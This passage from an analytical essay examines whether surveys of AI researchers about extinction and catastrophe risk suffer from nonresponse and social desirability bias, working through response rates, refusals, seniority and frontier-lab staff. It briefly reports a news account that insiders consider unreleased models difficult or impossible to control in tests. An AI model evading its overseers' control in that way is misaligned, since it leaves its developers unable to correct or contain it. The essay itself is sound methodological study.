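Another table in the same paper implies a much wider gap. In it, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad long-run outcome a chance of more than 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The table contradicts the rest of the paper. A group in which 71% answered above 10% cannot have a median of 5%, and these two groups would account for nearly all the respondents who gave 10% or more, leaving almost none among those who had thought a moderate amount. The medians are the safer evidence until someone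 traces the error.

The higher median has two obvious explanations. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, because they come across arguments they had not considered, or people who are already worried may think about it more. Grace and colleagues raise the second possibility but do not claim to know which is right. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. That would require asking the same people again after some of them had spent time on the subject.

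If people who think more about the subject are more worried and also more likely to reply, the survey overstates concern, whether the thinking or the worry came first. But the order affects how much weight to give the higher figure of 9%. If thinking about the subject makes people worry, the sample overrepresents better-informed people, which might not bother a reader who wants to know about the risk itself. If people think about the subject because they were already worried, the 9% should get no extra weight.

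Unequal interest in the subject would probably not change the results much. Suppose 40% of respondents had thought a lot about it, and that 49% of them put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 44% of the others (all invented figures, chosen to fit a small gap). The overall share is then 46%. If those who had thought a lot were twice as likely to reply, they would make up only a quarter of the people invited, and the true share would be about 45%. Even with a gap of 20 percentage points, the correction would be only three points. Eagerness would distort the survey badly only if people replied because they were worried, and not just because the subject interested them.

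### Comparing four surveys

If recognising the organisers or being eager to respond strongly affected the results, the answers should have shifted when the organisers became better known or the response rate changed. In four surveys, researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated how likely an extremely bad long-run outcome was.

| Survey | Who received invitations | Response rate | Median for an extremely bad outcome |
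|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (ESPAI) | NeurIPS and ICML authors | somewhat above 15% | 5% |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 20% | 2% |
| 2022 (ESPAI) | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 (ESPAI) | authors at six venues | 15% | 5% |

AI Impacts cites the first and last rows. Grace recalls that in 2016 MIRI was much less famous than it later became and AI Impacts was "extremely non-famous", yet the median was already 5%. Recognition of the organisers could hardly have produced that figure. The fall in the mean from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023 also suggests that recognition did not raise the figures, because the organisers were better known in 2023.

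The weakness of this argument is that researchers' opinions were changing too. Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and that the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. Yet the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. If it stayed the same despite these shifts in opinion, it might also stay the same despite a change in who replied. The pool of researchers invited also differed, since each wave went to those who had published in the previous year.

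The 2019 survey is awkward for AI Impacts because it had a higher response rate than the 2022 or 2023 surveys and a lower median. We would expect this if worried researchers reply to every survey and a higher response rate brings in more of their calmer colleagues. But the 2016 survey also had a higher response rate than the 2023 one, and its median was 5%. The organisers' fame doesn't explain the difference either, because two members of the 2019 team, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had written the 2016 paper with Grace.

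A change of opinion could explain the rise from 2% in 2019 to 5% in 2022, since language models improved greatly in those years, but it doesn't explain why the figure was 5% in 2016. Researchers may have become calmer and then more worried again, or the surveys may have attracted different people in ways the published details don't reveal. The true median may also have been near the lower edge of the 5% cluster all along, where a small difference in the sample is enough to move it to 2% or 3%. Four surveys are too few to decide between these explanations.

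Comparing early and late replies within one wave would avoid most of these difficulties, because everyone would come from the same mailing list and opinion in the field would have only weeks to change. In 2022 the first invitations drew responses from 8% to 9% of recipients, and reminders raised this to about 17%, so roughly half of the respondents answered only after a reminder. If worried researchers answer more eagerly, the early replies should show more concern than those that came after the third or fourth reminder. People who reply late are an imperfect stand-in for people who never reply, but a clear decline in concern from the first replies to the last would be the most direct sign yet that worried researchers are more eager to answer. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data for 2023, so if the files record when each person answered, anyone could check that wave.

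## Do researchers who reject the risk questions refuse to answer?

AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its survey in 2023, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He read the questions and declined, objecting that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. Both explained their reasons in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024).

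If many sceptics refuse to answer, as Dietterich did, the survey overstates concern. Such refusals can leave more evidence than worried researchers' eagerness to respond, because someone who opens a questionnaire, dislikes it and closes it still appears in the survey software's records.

### What the two researchers objected to

Dietterich complained that some questions told participants to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher expects. He argued that almost any answers to such questions could support alarming conclusions. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that such machines will ever exist and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do. That researcher puts the overall risk from such machines at 2%, but would correctly answer 10% to the survey question and count as concerned.

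However, this assumption probably did not produce the survey's main result. The three direct questions about extinction did not include it, and their median answers were at least as high as the median answer to the long-run question. Some participants may still have made the assumption, because they had already answered the long-run question. Asking some participants the direct question first would test this.

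Van Erven complained that the survey asked about extinction without naming a mechanism or making clear what the imagined AI could do or when it would arrive. The version of the question that named loss of control came closest to giving a mechanism, and it did not make respondents less worried. But "human inability to control" AI does not explain how a system would kill or disempower everyone, so van Erven's objection applies to all three versions.

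Both researchers also disliked where such surveys direct attention. Van Erven called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems that already exist. Dietterich wanted careful research to assess each risk, and policies to reduce it. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

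The 2023 questionnaire covered more familiar harms too, so it was broader than its critics suggest, although headlines focused on the extinction figures. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 participants how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh by the number of participants who thought it deserved extreme concern.

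Some researchers also distrust AI Impacts, the organisation that runs the survey. It has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism. A researcher who thinks that movement already has too much influence over AI policy has a reason to refuse to take part, whatever the questions are.

### A tiny probability or no probability

Researchers who think the risk questions are badly posed might refuse to answer because they may have no probability to report and do not want to enter a figure they do not believe. They may find "high-level machine intelligence" too vague to reason about, or believe that nobody has any basis for a number. Researchers who think the risk is very low can still answer, since the questionnaire can record an estimate of one in a million.

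Researchers who reject the question complicate the definition of nonresponse bias, because they may have no answer to compare. Suppose 10% of those invited reject the question, and 57.8% of the others put the risk at 5% or more. Then 52% of everyone invited puts the risk that high, compared with 57.8% of those willing to give a number. Both figures are correct, but a headline about what "AI researchers" believe should either use the lower one or mention that the higher one excludes people who reject the question.

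Economists have a similar problem with contingent valuation, a method that asks people how much they would pay for something without a market price, such as a cleaner environment. *Incorporating Zero and Missing Responses into CVM with Open-Ended* separates "true zeros", from people who place no value on an improvement, from "protest zeros", from people who reject the scenario. A protester may think polluters should pay, or the survey is a waste of time. Halstead, Luloff and Stevens, in *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation*, warn that protesters may value the thing more or less than average, so excluding them could bias the results. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, asked people what they would pay for better animal welfare. About a third of participants protested, but most of the protesters did not value the improvement at zero.

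Similarly, we can't assume that every AI researcher who rejects the extinction question would have answered 0%, or even less than 5%. Neither Dietterich nor van Erven gave a probability in the article. Researchers who reject the question are probably less concerned on average than those who answer it, but treating them all as unconcerned gives only an upper limit on how much their absence raises the survey's estimate of concern.

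A survey can measure how many people reject a question by letting them say so. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of computational linguists, let participants agree or disagree with each statement, or answer that the question was ill-posed, that they were insufficiently informed, or that they preferred not to say. Together, the last three answers made up less than 20% of responses to each question, and less than 10% for three quarters of them.

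The 36% who found a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible are a share of those who agreed or disagreed, which excludes anyone who chose one of the other three answers. Even if nearly 20% of participants had chosen one of those three, about 29% of all participants would have agreed. The real figure is probably closer to 36%, because the most common of the three across the survey was "insufficiently informed", and participants chose it mostly on other subjects.

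The statement about catastrophe nevertheless drew a lot of criticism, some of it from people who were worried about AI. Some participants said they would have agreed with a milder comparison than all-out nuclear war. Others objected to describing AI systems as making decisions, because people decide how to build and use them.

Researchers can focus on present harms and still worry about a future catastrophe. Michael and colleagues found that 46% of women and 53% of members of underrepresented minorities considered such a catastrophe plausible, higher shares than among other respondents. They suggest that the difference may arise because technology already harms these groups disproportionately. If so, some of the researchers who want more attention paid to present harms may also be among the most worried about the future.

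These results come from the 5% of the target population who took part, so they can't show how many people rejected the whole survey. The ESPAI offers even less evidence, because its long-run question had no option for rejecting the premise and was the only question participants could not skip. Someone who found it meaningless had to divide 100% among the five outcomes or abandon the survey. The questions about the eleven scenarios allowed the answer "I don't understand", but at most 22 participants chose it for any one scenario.

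### When a sceptic could leave

Despite the vague invitation, a sceptic could have recognised the survey from earlier waves. Dietterich evidently knew the series, because he remarked that the questions had the same slant "as in previous years". Others who knew it may have deleted the email, and nobody can distinguish them from the rest of the 15,189 people who never opened the questionnaire.

Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 (about 15%) left without answering anything. AI Impacts points out that they saw at most three pages, because the third contained the compulsory question, and that this was the first page to mention extinction. Many of them had probably left before reaching it. Some may have been put off earlier, since half of the participants first saw the eleven scenarios, which included the catastrophe caused by badly set goals. Others may have opened the link on a phone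 or decided they didn't have fifteen minutes to spare.

In the worst case, all 492 were sceptics who would have put the risk below 5%. Adding them to the 2,778 respondents lowers the share who put the risk at 5% or more from 57.8% to about 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. But if even 8% of those who left would have answered 5% or more, the median would stay at 5%. If half of them left for reasons unrelated to their opinions, and held the same range of views as the respondents, the share would be about 53% even if the other half were all sceptics.

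The 49% figure describes the people who opened the questionnaire. It also applies to everyone invited if opinions didn't affect who opened it, because then 15% of the people who never opened it would also have left after seeing the questions if they had opened it.

About 95% of participants who answered at least one question finished the survey. Even the most skipped question, about when machines could replace AI researchers, got an answer from 90% of those who saw it. Only 74 of the 2,778 participants gave no answer to the long-run question. If all 74 were sceptics, the 49% would fall to 48%.

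Given the high completion rate, AI Impacts argues that it would be surprising if many researchers had refused the survey because they expected questions about extinction. Most participants did not know such questions were coming, so if many researchers objected strongly to them, many participants should have quit when they reached one, but few did.

This is a good argument, but quitting partway through is different from declining to start. The direct extinction questions appeared near the end, when participants had already answered most of the survey and could look forward to $50. Van Erven objected to the questions and took part anyway. Someone with the same objections who knew about the questions in advance could have skipped the survey and lost only the payment. Van Erven now knows about them, as do other participants who came to regret taking part. Refusals could therefore become more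 common with each wave, even if researchers' opinions stay the same.

Completion was much lower in 2022, when 738 people started the survey and only 559 answered the long-run question. Of those 559, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. On the extreme assumption that everyone who started but did not answer would have given it less than 10%, the share drops to 36% in 2022 and from 38% to 37% in 2023. The apparent fall in concern between the two years then disappears. People abandon long questionnaires for many reasons, so the true effect was probably much smaller, but the gap in completion still makes the comparison less reliable.

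Many sceptics did answer in 2023, as 42% of respondents to the long-run question gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues also asked 671 participants how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". On another question, 39% said that faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 35% chose slower progress. People who dismiss the public's fears or want faster progress clearly did not boycott the survey as a group. They could still be underrepresented, because a group that makes up half of the respondents may make up more than half of those invited.

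### Twelve people who explained their refusal

The 2024 survey gave people who declined a link to explain why, and twelve used it. Two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, among other motives. They expected this kind of research to lead to advocacy for slowing AI progress and to attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems", which they wanted to prevent. Both reasons sound sceptical, though someone worried about systemic problems may also see a real chance of catastrophe.

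Grace also knows of a few other researchers who refused because of their opinions. She writes that, based on the poll, such refusals could account for "something like 10%" of nonrespondents, but she doubts the figure is that high and thinks the effect would be small even if it were.

In the 2023 survey, 10% of the 15,681 nonrespondents is about 1,570 people. If they would all have put the risk below 5%, and the other nonrespondents had the same range of views as the respondents, the share of researchers who put it at 5% or more would be about 53%. The median would still be 5%, as Grace says, but the share would have fallen more than halfway from 57.8% to 50%.

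Two out of twelve is 17%, and at that rate the share would be just under 50%. It would fall to 50% if about 16% of nonrespondents, or some 2,500 people, were principled sceptics. Even if they included all 492 people who opened the questionnaire and left, about 2,000 others would have to have refused without opening it. That is about one in eight of the people who never opened it, which is a lot given that the invitation did not mention risk.

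Twelve replies are too few to show whether the true rate is above or below 16%. Even if the twelve had been a random sample of nonrespondents, the confidence interval would run from about 2% to 48%. At the low end, refusals would hardly change the result. At the high end, they would reduce the share of researchers who put the risk at 5% or more to about 34%.

The twelve were not a random sample either. They chose to follow a link and explain themselves, and people with a complaint are more likely to do that than people who ignored the email. This probably makes principled refusal look more common than it is. But AI Impacts notes that people who say they have no time might have found some if they had been more concerned. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she generally doesn't respond to strangers who email her asking for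 more work. Someone like her probably wouldn't follow a link in the same email to explain why.

A better method would be to contact a few hundred randomly chosen nonrespondents personally and ask only why they did not take part. Some would still not answer, but surveyors would learn much more about refusals than they would from an optional link.

### Worried researchers may refuse too

A worried researcher could also refuse on principle. Much of the ESPAI asks when AI will reach various milestones, and someone who fears a race to build more powerful systems may think that published forecasts of rapid progress encourage investors and rival companies. Others may not want to help any research they think speeds up AI. If these researchers don't respond, the survey understates concern.

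There is less evidence that worried researchers refuse to answer than that sceptics do. Dietterich declined because he thought the survey gave too much weight to existential risk, but AI Impacts describes no case of a worried researcher refusing for fear of speeding up AI. AI safety researchers were enthusiastic about the survey, which suggests that worried researchers are willing to answer, though one outside that community might see it as another project promoting the technology.

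The table shows how refusals by sceptics or by worried researchers would change the 2023 results, assuming that the sceptics would have put the risk below 5%, the worried researchers would have put it at 10% or more, and all other nonrespondents resemble the respondents.

| Who refuses on principle | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 58% | 38% |
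| Only the 492 who opened the survey and left, all sceptics | 56% | 37% |
| 10% of nonrespondents, all sceptics | 53% | 35% |
| 17% of nonrespondents, all sceptics | just under 50% | 33% |
| 5% sceptics and 5% worried researchers | 57% | 39% |
| 10% of nonrespondents, all worried | 61% | 43% |

If equal numbers of sceptical and worried researchers refused to answer, their refusals would nearly cancel out. If 10% of nonrespondents were sceptics refusing on principle, the selection ratio would be about 1.2, below the 1.37 needed to bring the median below 5%. The median could still fall that far if worried researchers were also somewhat more eager to respond, because the two effects multiply. If each effect produced a ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio would be 1.44, and about 49% of researchers would put the risk at 5% or more.

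## Are busy senior and industry researchers less worried?

Margaret Mitchell, a scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the 2023 invitation because it was a stranger's request for more work. She told Scientific American that surveys like this tend to get responses from people who have less email to answer or are keen to be heard, "so more junior people". She thought this could make the answers less wise.

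A shortage of senior people does not bias the result unless senior people also hold different views. Every left-handed researcher could ignore the survey without changing the share who are concerned, as long as left-handed researchers worry about AI as much as everyone else does. For any group, the effect of adding its missing members back is:

change in total = (group's share of those invited − group's share of respondents) × (concerned share of the group − concerned share of everyone else)

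If either bracket is zero, the estimate doesn't change. The shares of concerned researchers have to come from people who replied, so the calculation assumes that members of the group who didn't reply are as concerned as those who did.

### Who was missing in 2023

Grace and colleagues looked up public details on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents, and some entries were best guesses. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, or about 10% instead of 15%. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. If 30% of nonrespondents worked in industry (an invented figure), about 18% of respondents would have too, and about 10% of industry researchers would have replied, compared with 17% of everyone else.

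*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that respondents to the 2016 ESPAI had also spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than nonrespondents. Mitchell was therefore right about who answers, although the gap is moderate and many highly cited authors still responded.

### What senior respondents answered

The table shows the share of respondents in each group who gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 5% chance. The groups overlap, since anyone with 10,000 citations also has 1,000.

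| Respondents | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

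Highly cited researchers were about as concerned as everyone else, but the share of researchers who were concerned fell with each step up in years spent in their field. Veterans may be less concerned because they remember earlier predictions about AI that failed, or because they work in older branches of the subject, further from today's language models. The survey data cannot separate these explanations.

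The differences could also be partly due to chance. Grace and colleagues do not give the size of each group, but their charts of forecast dates by citation count and by time in the field cover only 229 and 208 people, respectively. The risk question went to everyone, so the groups in the table are probably somewhat larger, but the most senior ones must still be small. In a group of 50, the margin of error on a share near 50% is about 14 percentage points.

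Mitchell's remark about wisdom raises a separate issue from bias. Someone who trusts long experience above all might want to give veterans extra weight, instead of just restoring them to their share of the field. Counting only people with at least 20 years in their field would put the median risk slightly below 5%, while counting only those with at least 10,000 citations would leave it at 5%. The definition of seniority therefore affects the headline figure, though roughly half of each group sees a risk of at least 5%.

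### What industry respondents answered

Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad long-run outcome and 5% on the extinction questions. The median for an extremely good outcome was slightly higher in industry (12.75%) than in academia (10%).

Industry researchers and other researchers can have the same median even if their levels of concern differ, because so many people answer 5%. If about a fifth of industry researchers answered exactly 5%, as respondents in general seem to have done, their median would be 5% whether 50% or 70% of them were concerned (answered 5% or more). Any correction for industry therefore has to allow for any share from 50% to 70%.

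### Adding the missing people back

Correcting for highly cited authors' lower response rate requires knowing what share of those invited had at least 1,000 citations. If it was 20%, they made up 13.8% of respondents, because they replied at 69% of the overall rate. Of the highly cited respondents, 59.0% were concerned, compared with 57.8% of all respondents, so the figure for everyone else must have been 57.6%. Restoring highly cited authors to 20% of the sample would raise the total by 6.2% of the 1.4-point gap between the groups, or about 0.1 percentage points, to 57.9%.

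The same steps work for people with at least 20 years in their field. If they were 10% of those invited, they were 6.7% of respondents, because they were a third less likely to reply than the average invitee. The table also includes industry researchers, using the invented 30% from above and both ends of the range for their level of concern.

| Group | Share of those invited | Share of respondents | Concerned in group | Concerned among others | Change in total, in points |
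|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 citations | 20% | 13.8% | 59.0% | 57.6% | +0.1 |
| At least 20 years in field | 10% | 6.7% | 48.0% | 58.5% | −0.35 |
| Industry, if less concerned | 28% | 18% | 50% | 59.5% | −0.9 |
| Industry, if more concerned | 28% | 18% | 70% | 55% | +1.5 |

The share of respondents answering 5% or more would have to fall by 7.8 points before the median dropped below 5%. The reductions for veterans and for industry add up to about 1.3 points, though this is approximate because some people belong to both groups. A selection ratio of about 1.05 would produce a reduction of that size, but moving the median would take a ratio of 1.37.

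Errors in the assumed figures would make little difference. If highly cited authors were really 20 points less concerned than everyone else, restoring them would lower the total by only 1.2 points. Missing industry researchers would bring it down to 50% only if they were about 78 points less concerned than everyone else. Grace and colleagues therefore have good grounds to conclude that differences in seniority had little effect, provided that the senior people who replied resemble the ones who didn't.

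### Senior people who made time to answer

About 90% of the highly cited authors did not reply, and the correction assumes that the 10% who did are representative of the rest. Mitchell's comment gives a reason to doubt this. She expected replies from people with time to spare and from people keen to be heard. A doctoral student might easily have the time, but a busy senior researcher is more likely to reply because the subject matters to them. The $50 payment is also worth less to someone on a high salary. Interest in the subject could therefore affect who replies more among senior researchers than among junior ones.

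If worried senior researchers were more likely to reply than their peers, senior respondents would look more worried than junior respondents, assuming both groups held the same views overall. The 2023 answers do not fit that pattern, since highly cited respondents were about as concerned as the rest and veterans were less concerned. But the few senior researchers who reply might still be more worried than their peers, if senior researchers as a whole are much less worried than junior ones and the two effects cancel out.

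The difference between highly cited authors who answered and those who didn't would have to be large to matter on its own. Suppose again that highly cited authors were 20% of those invited, and that only 40% of their nonrespondents were concerned, compared with 59% of their respondents. The total for the whole field would then be about 54.5%, if everyone else's answers were representative. For the total to fall to 50%, only 15% of the highly cited nonrespondents could be concerned. Concerned highly cited authors would then have been about six times as likely to reply as unconcerned ones.

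There is little other evidence on senior academics. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors by the Generation Lab, a polling firm. Asked where "we will land with AI in the end", 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17% were somewhat or extremely pessimistic. Optimism does not rule out concern, since most ESPAI respondents were also optimists and nearly half of those optimists were concerned. The professors did not give a probability of catastrophe and, like the ESPAI respondents, they chose whether to reply.

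Mitchell objected to requests from people she didn't know, so researchers might be more likely to answer a colleague. A survey team could pick 200 highly cited nonrespondents at random and have someone they know ask each of them only the long-run question. Even if only 120 answered, a difference as large as the one between 59% and 15% would be obvious.

### Staff at the leading AI companies

The "industry" category includes both people who detect credit card fraud and people who train the most advanced models at OpenAI or Anthropic, so its median of 5% could hide large differences between them. Staff at these frontier labs may be more worried than other researchers, because they see new systems before the public does and some took the job out of concern about safety. Or they may be less worried, because people who expect disaster might not want to build the technology. Their salaries and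 shares also give them a reason to play down the risk when asked.

Many industry researchers were never on the 2023 mailing list, since a frontier lab can have hundreds of people working on a model without publishing the work at a conference. Mitchell similarly complained that the list left out researchers who publish at FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of AI.

The news article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to those sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some insiders think the problem has a solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees at frontier companies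 said their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks are. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

This is good evidence that such fears exist among people who know the systems well, but not of how common they are. "Many" could be a tenth of the staff or most of them. Alarmed people have more reason to speak to a reporter than others do, so the selection problem is worse than in a survey sent to everyone. The sources also spoke about releasing particular models, and someone can think a model is too dangerous to release without giving human extinction a 5% chance. Their fears date from 2026, three years after the ESPAI respondents answered.

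A survey can describe AI researchers in general fairly well without frontier-lab staff. If they were 3% of the field (another invented figure), including them would raise the share of all AI researchers who are concerned by only 1.3 points if every one of them were concerned, and lower it by 1.7 points if none were. But a survey without them provides almost no evidence about what the people building the most advanced systems believe.

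### Panels that recruit named experts

Some research groups try to recruit a list of prominent people instead of writing to everyone who has published. Murphy and colleagues run the largest effort of this kind, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for the Forecasting Research Institute. They approached highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. In the first three surveys, which began in June 2025, 339 experts took part. The computer scientists among them had a median of 7,100 citations, and more than half were professors.

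The panel reached senior people, but its response rate was low. Of the 719 computer scientists on the organisers' list, 61 completed at least one survey, or about 8%. Of the 1,640 people on the industry list, 57 did, or about 3%. Recommendations from people the organisers had invited added 172 names. The organisers pay each expert $2,000 a year to complete a monthly survey, or about $167 per survey, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each one. That hourly rate is only a little higher than the ESPAI's $50 for 16 minutes, and the panel requires a much longer commitment. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and the second.

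Because the organisers drew up the list themselves, they could compare the people on it with the people who took part.

| Trait | Invited | Took part in the first survey |
|---|---|---|
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% |
| Has ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% |
| More than 10 years of experience | 56% | 50% |
| Average citations, top-cited computer scientists | 148,000 | 120,000 |

Within this already prominent group, experience and citations made little difference to who took part, but people outside the top labs were about 2.5 times as likely to take part as people inside them. Recruiting experts by name therefore did not solve the shortage of frontier-lab staff among respondents.

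People with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else. Murphy and colleagues define such ties broadly, counting anyone who has had funding from the movement or who works on AI safety or catastrophic risk. Christiano's intuition about the ESPAI would not have predicted that a trait linked to opinion would affect participation among AI experts this much.

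This affects the overall share who are concerned less than it might seem to, because few of those invited had ties to effective altruism. If 90% of people with such ties were concerned, and 50% of everyone else, then 56% of those invited and 61% of those taking part would be concerned, a selection ratio of about 1.26. That alone would not move the ESPAI's median, which would take a ratio of 1.37. The comparison is loose, since joining a monthly forecasting panel is a bigger decision than answering one questionnaire, and the two organisations approached different people.

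Murphy and colleagues correct for the measured differences by raking, which adjusts respondents' weights until the sample matches the invited group on each trait. After weighting, top-lab staff made up 16% of the sample and people with ties to effective altruism 12%. Weighting hardly changed the results. However, these early surveys asked about topics such as electricity use, mathematics benchmarks and AI at work, and people's ties to effective altruism probably predict their views on catastrophe much better than their views on electricity. Raking also has the same limit as the corrections for the ESPAI. It gives more weight to the lab staff who took part, but doesn't show whether they resemble those who declined.

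The panel has since addressed catastrophe directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey from May and June 2026, in which experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

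The ESPAI's 5% lies between these two figures, so there is no sign that prominent experts as a group dismiss the risk. The questions differ too much for a closer comparison. Killing a tenth of humanity is less severe than extinction, but the panel's definition leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. In addition, more than half of the experts in the first three surveys were economists or policy specialists rather than people who develop AI.

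Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of frontier labs predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much sooner than the median panellist expects. In its forecasts for slow and rapid progress, the panel linked faster progress to greater danger. If lab staff share their leaders' expectations and also make that link, they should be more worried than other researchers. This evidence is indirect, however, and the early surveys found only small differences between industry experts and the rest, although none of those surveys focused on catastrophe.

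In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, Karger and colleagues found a lower estimate among recruited AI experts, who gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The confidence interval ran from about 0.5% to 10%, so experts could be much less worried than the ESPAI respondents or somewhat more worried.

Other studies recruit people because they work on AI risk, so their results are unsuitable for measuring opinion in the field. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Of its 272 experts, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years. According to the University of Queensland's summary (2026), they thought that if the world took no action over the next five years, 18 of 24 types of risk would each be more than 10%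 likely to cause a catastrophe, which could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. These specialists may well understand the dangers better than most AI researchers, but the group probably includes too few sceptics, because people who doubt that AI is dangerous seldom spend years studying its risks.

A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), had 111 participants, of whom 87 reached its final third. The paper acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and separates academia, industry and AI safety to reduce the problem. This stops a surplus of safety researchers from distorting the figures for the other two groups, but it does not help if the industry researchers who answered were unusually interested in safety.

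None of these studies includes many people from the frontier labs. In the Delphi study, nine experts worked at a frontier AI company. In the early LEAP surveys, 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if those 20 had been a random sample of their colleagues, the margin of error on the share who were concerned would be about 22 percentage points, so a result of 50% would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 28% to 72%.

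## Do researchers say what they really think?

Persuading more frontier-lab staff to take part would help only if they answered honestly. The calculations so far assume that a respondent who writes 5% believes 5%. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers others would approve of, undermines that assumption however many people respond.

The same pressure can also keep people from taking the survey. A researcher who is embarrassed to worry about extinction might answer 1% despite believing the risk is higher, or might delete the invitation. Money and reminders can persuade some of these people to take part, but not to be candid, so a higher response rate could replace missing answers with misleading ones.

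### How much shading it would take

Let *T* be the share of respondents who are really concerned, *h* the fraction of them who hide it, and *e* the fraction of unconcerned respondents who exaggerate enough to count as concerned. The reported share *R* is then:

*R* = *T*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *T*)*e*

Solving for *T* gives the correction:

*T* = (*R* − *e*) / (1 − *h* − *e*)

The table applies this to the 57.8% of respondents in 2023 who gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 5% chance. The last column shows how large the selection ratio would have to be to bring the median for everyone invited below 5%.

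| Concerned who hide it | Unconcerned who exaggerate | True share of respondents at 5% or more | Selection ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 58% | 1.37 |
| 10% | 0% | 64% | 1.8 |
| 0% | 10% | 53% | 1.13 |
| 0% | 16% | just under 50% | none |
| 10% | 10% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 63% | 1.7 |

If no respondents hid their concern and exaggeration were the only source of error, about one in six unconcerned respondents would have to have exaggerated for the true median to be below 5%. Less exaggeration would be enough if worried researchers were also slightly more likely to reply. If concerned respondents understate their concern at the same rate as unconcerned respondents exaggerate theirs, the errors largely cancel out.

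### Motives for hiding concern and for exaggerating it

A worried researcher might keep quiet to protect a reputation for rigour, since arguments about extinction are about systems nobody has built yet. Michael and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, in which an early-career researcher avoids an important topic because they believe colleagues don't value it and reviewers would reject the work. AI Impacts notes that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and a worried researcher who believed this would expect to be the only one.

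Others may not want to feed hype, because a technology that could end humanity also sounds powerful enough to be worth investing in. Company staff may fear embarrassing an employer whose shares they own, and the reported fears of frontier-lab staff reached the public through unnamed sources. Owning shares can also lead someone to believe sincerely that the risk is small. That bias in judgement would affect their answer even if nobody else could see the answer.

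Researchers may also overstate their concern because worry can sound responsible. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent researchers signed both. By the time of the ESPAI that October, a respondent who thought the risk was negligible might have felt that answering 0% would look careless.

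Some respondents might also have guessed what the organisers hoped to find and answered accordingly. Grace's 2022 trial of logos doesn't test this, because she did not compare people's answers.

Both pressures could lead people to write 5%, which seems neither complacent nor alarmist. Suppose 5% of respondents believed the risk was lower than that but wrote 5%, and another 5% believed it was at least 10% but also wrote 5%. The survey would then overstate the share who put the risk at 5% or more (58% reported, 53% true) and understate the share who put it at 10% or more (38% reported, 43% true). The median would still be 5%.

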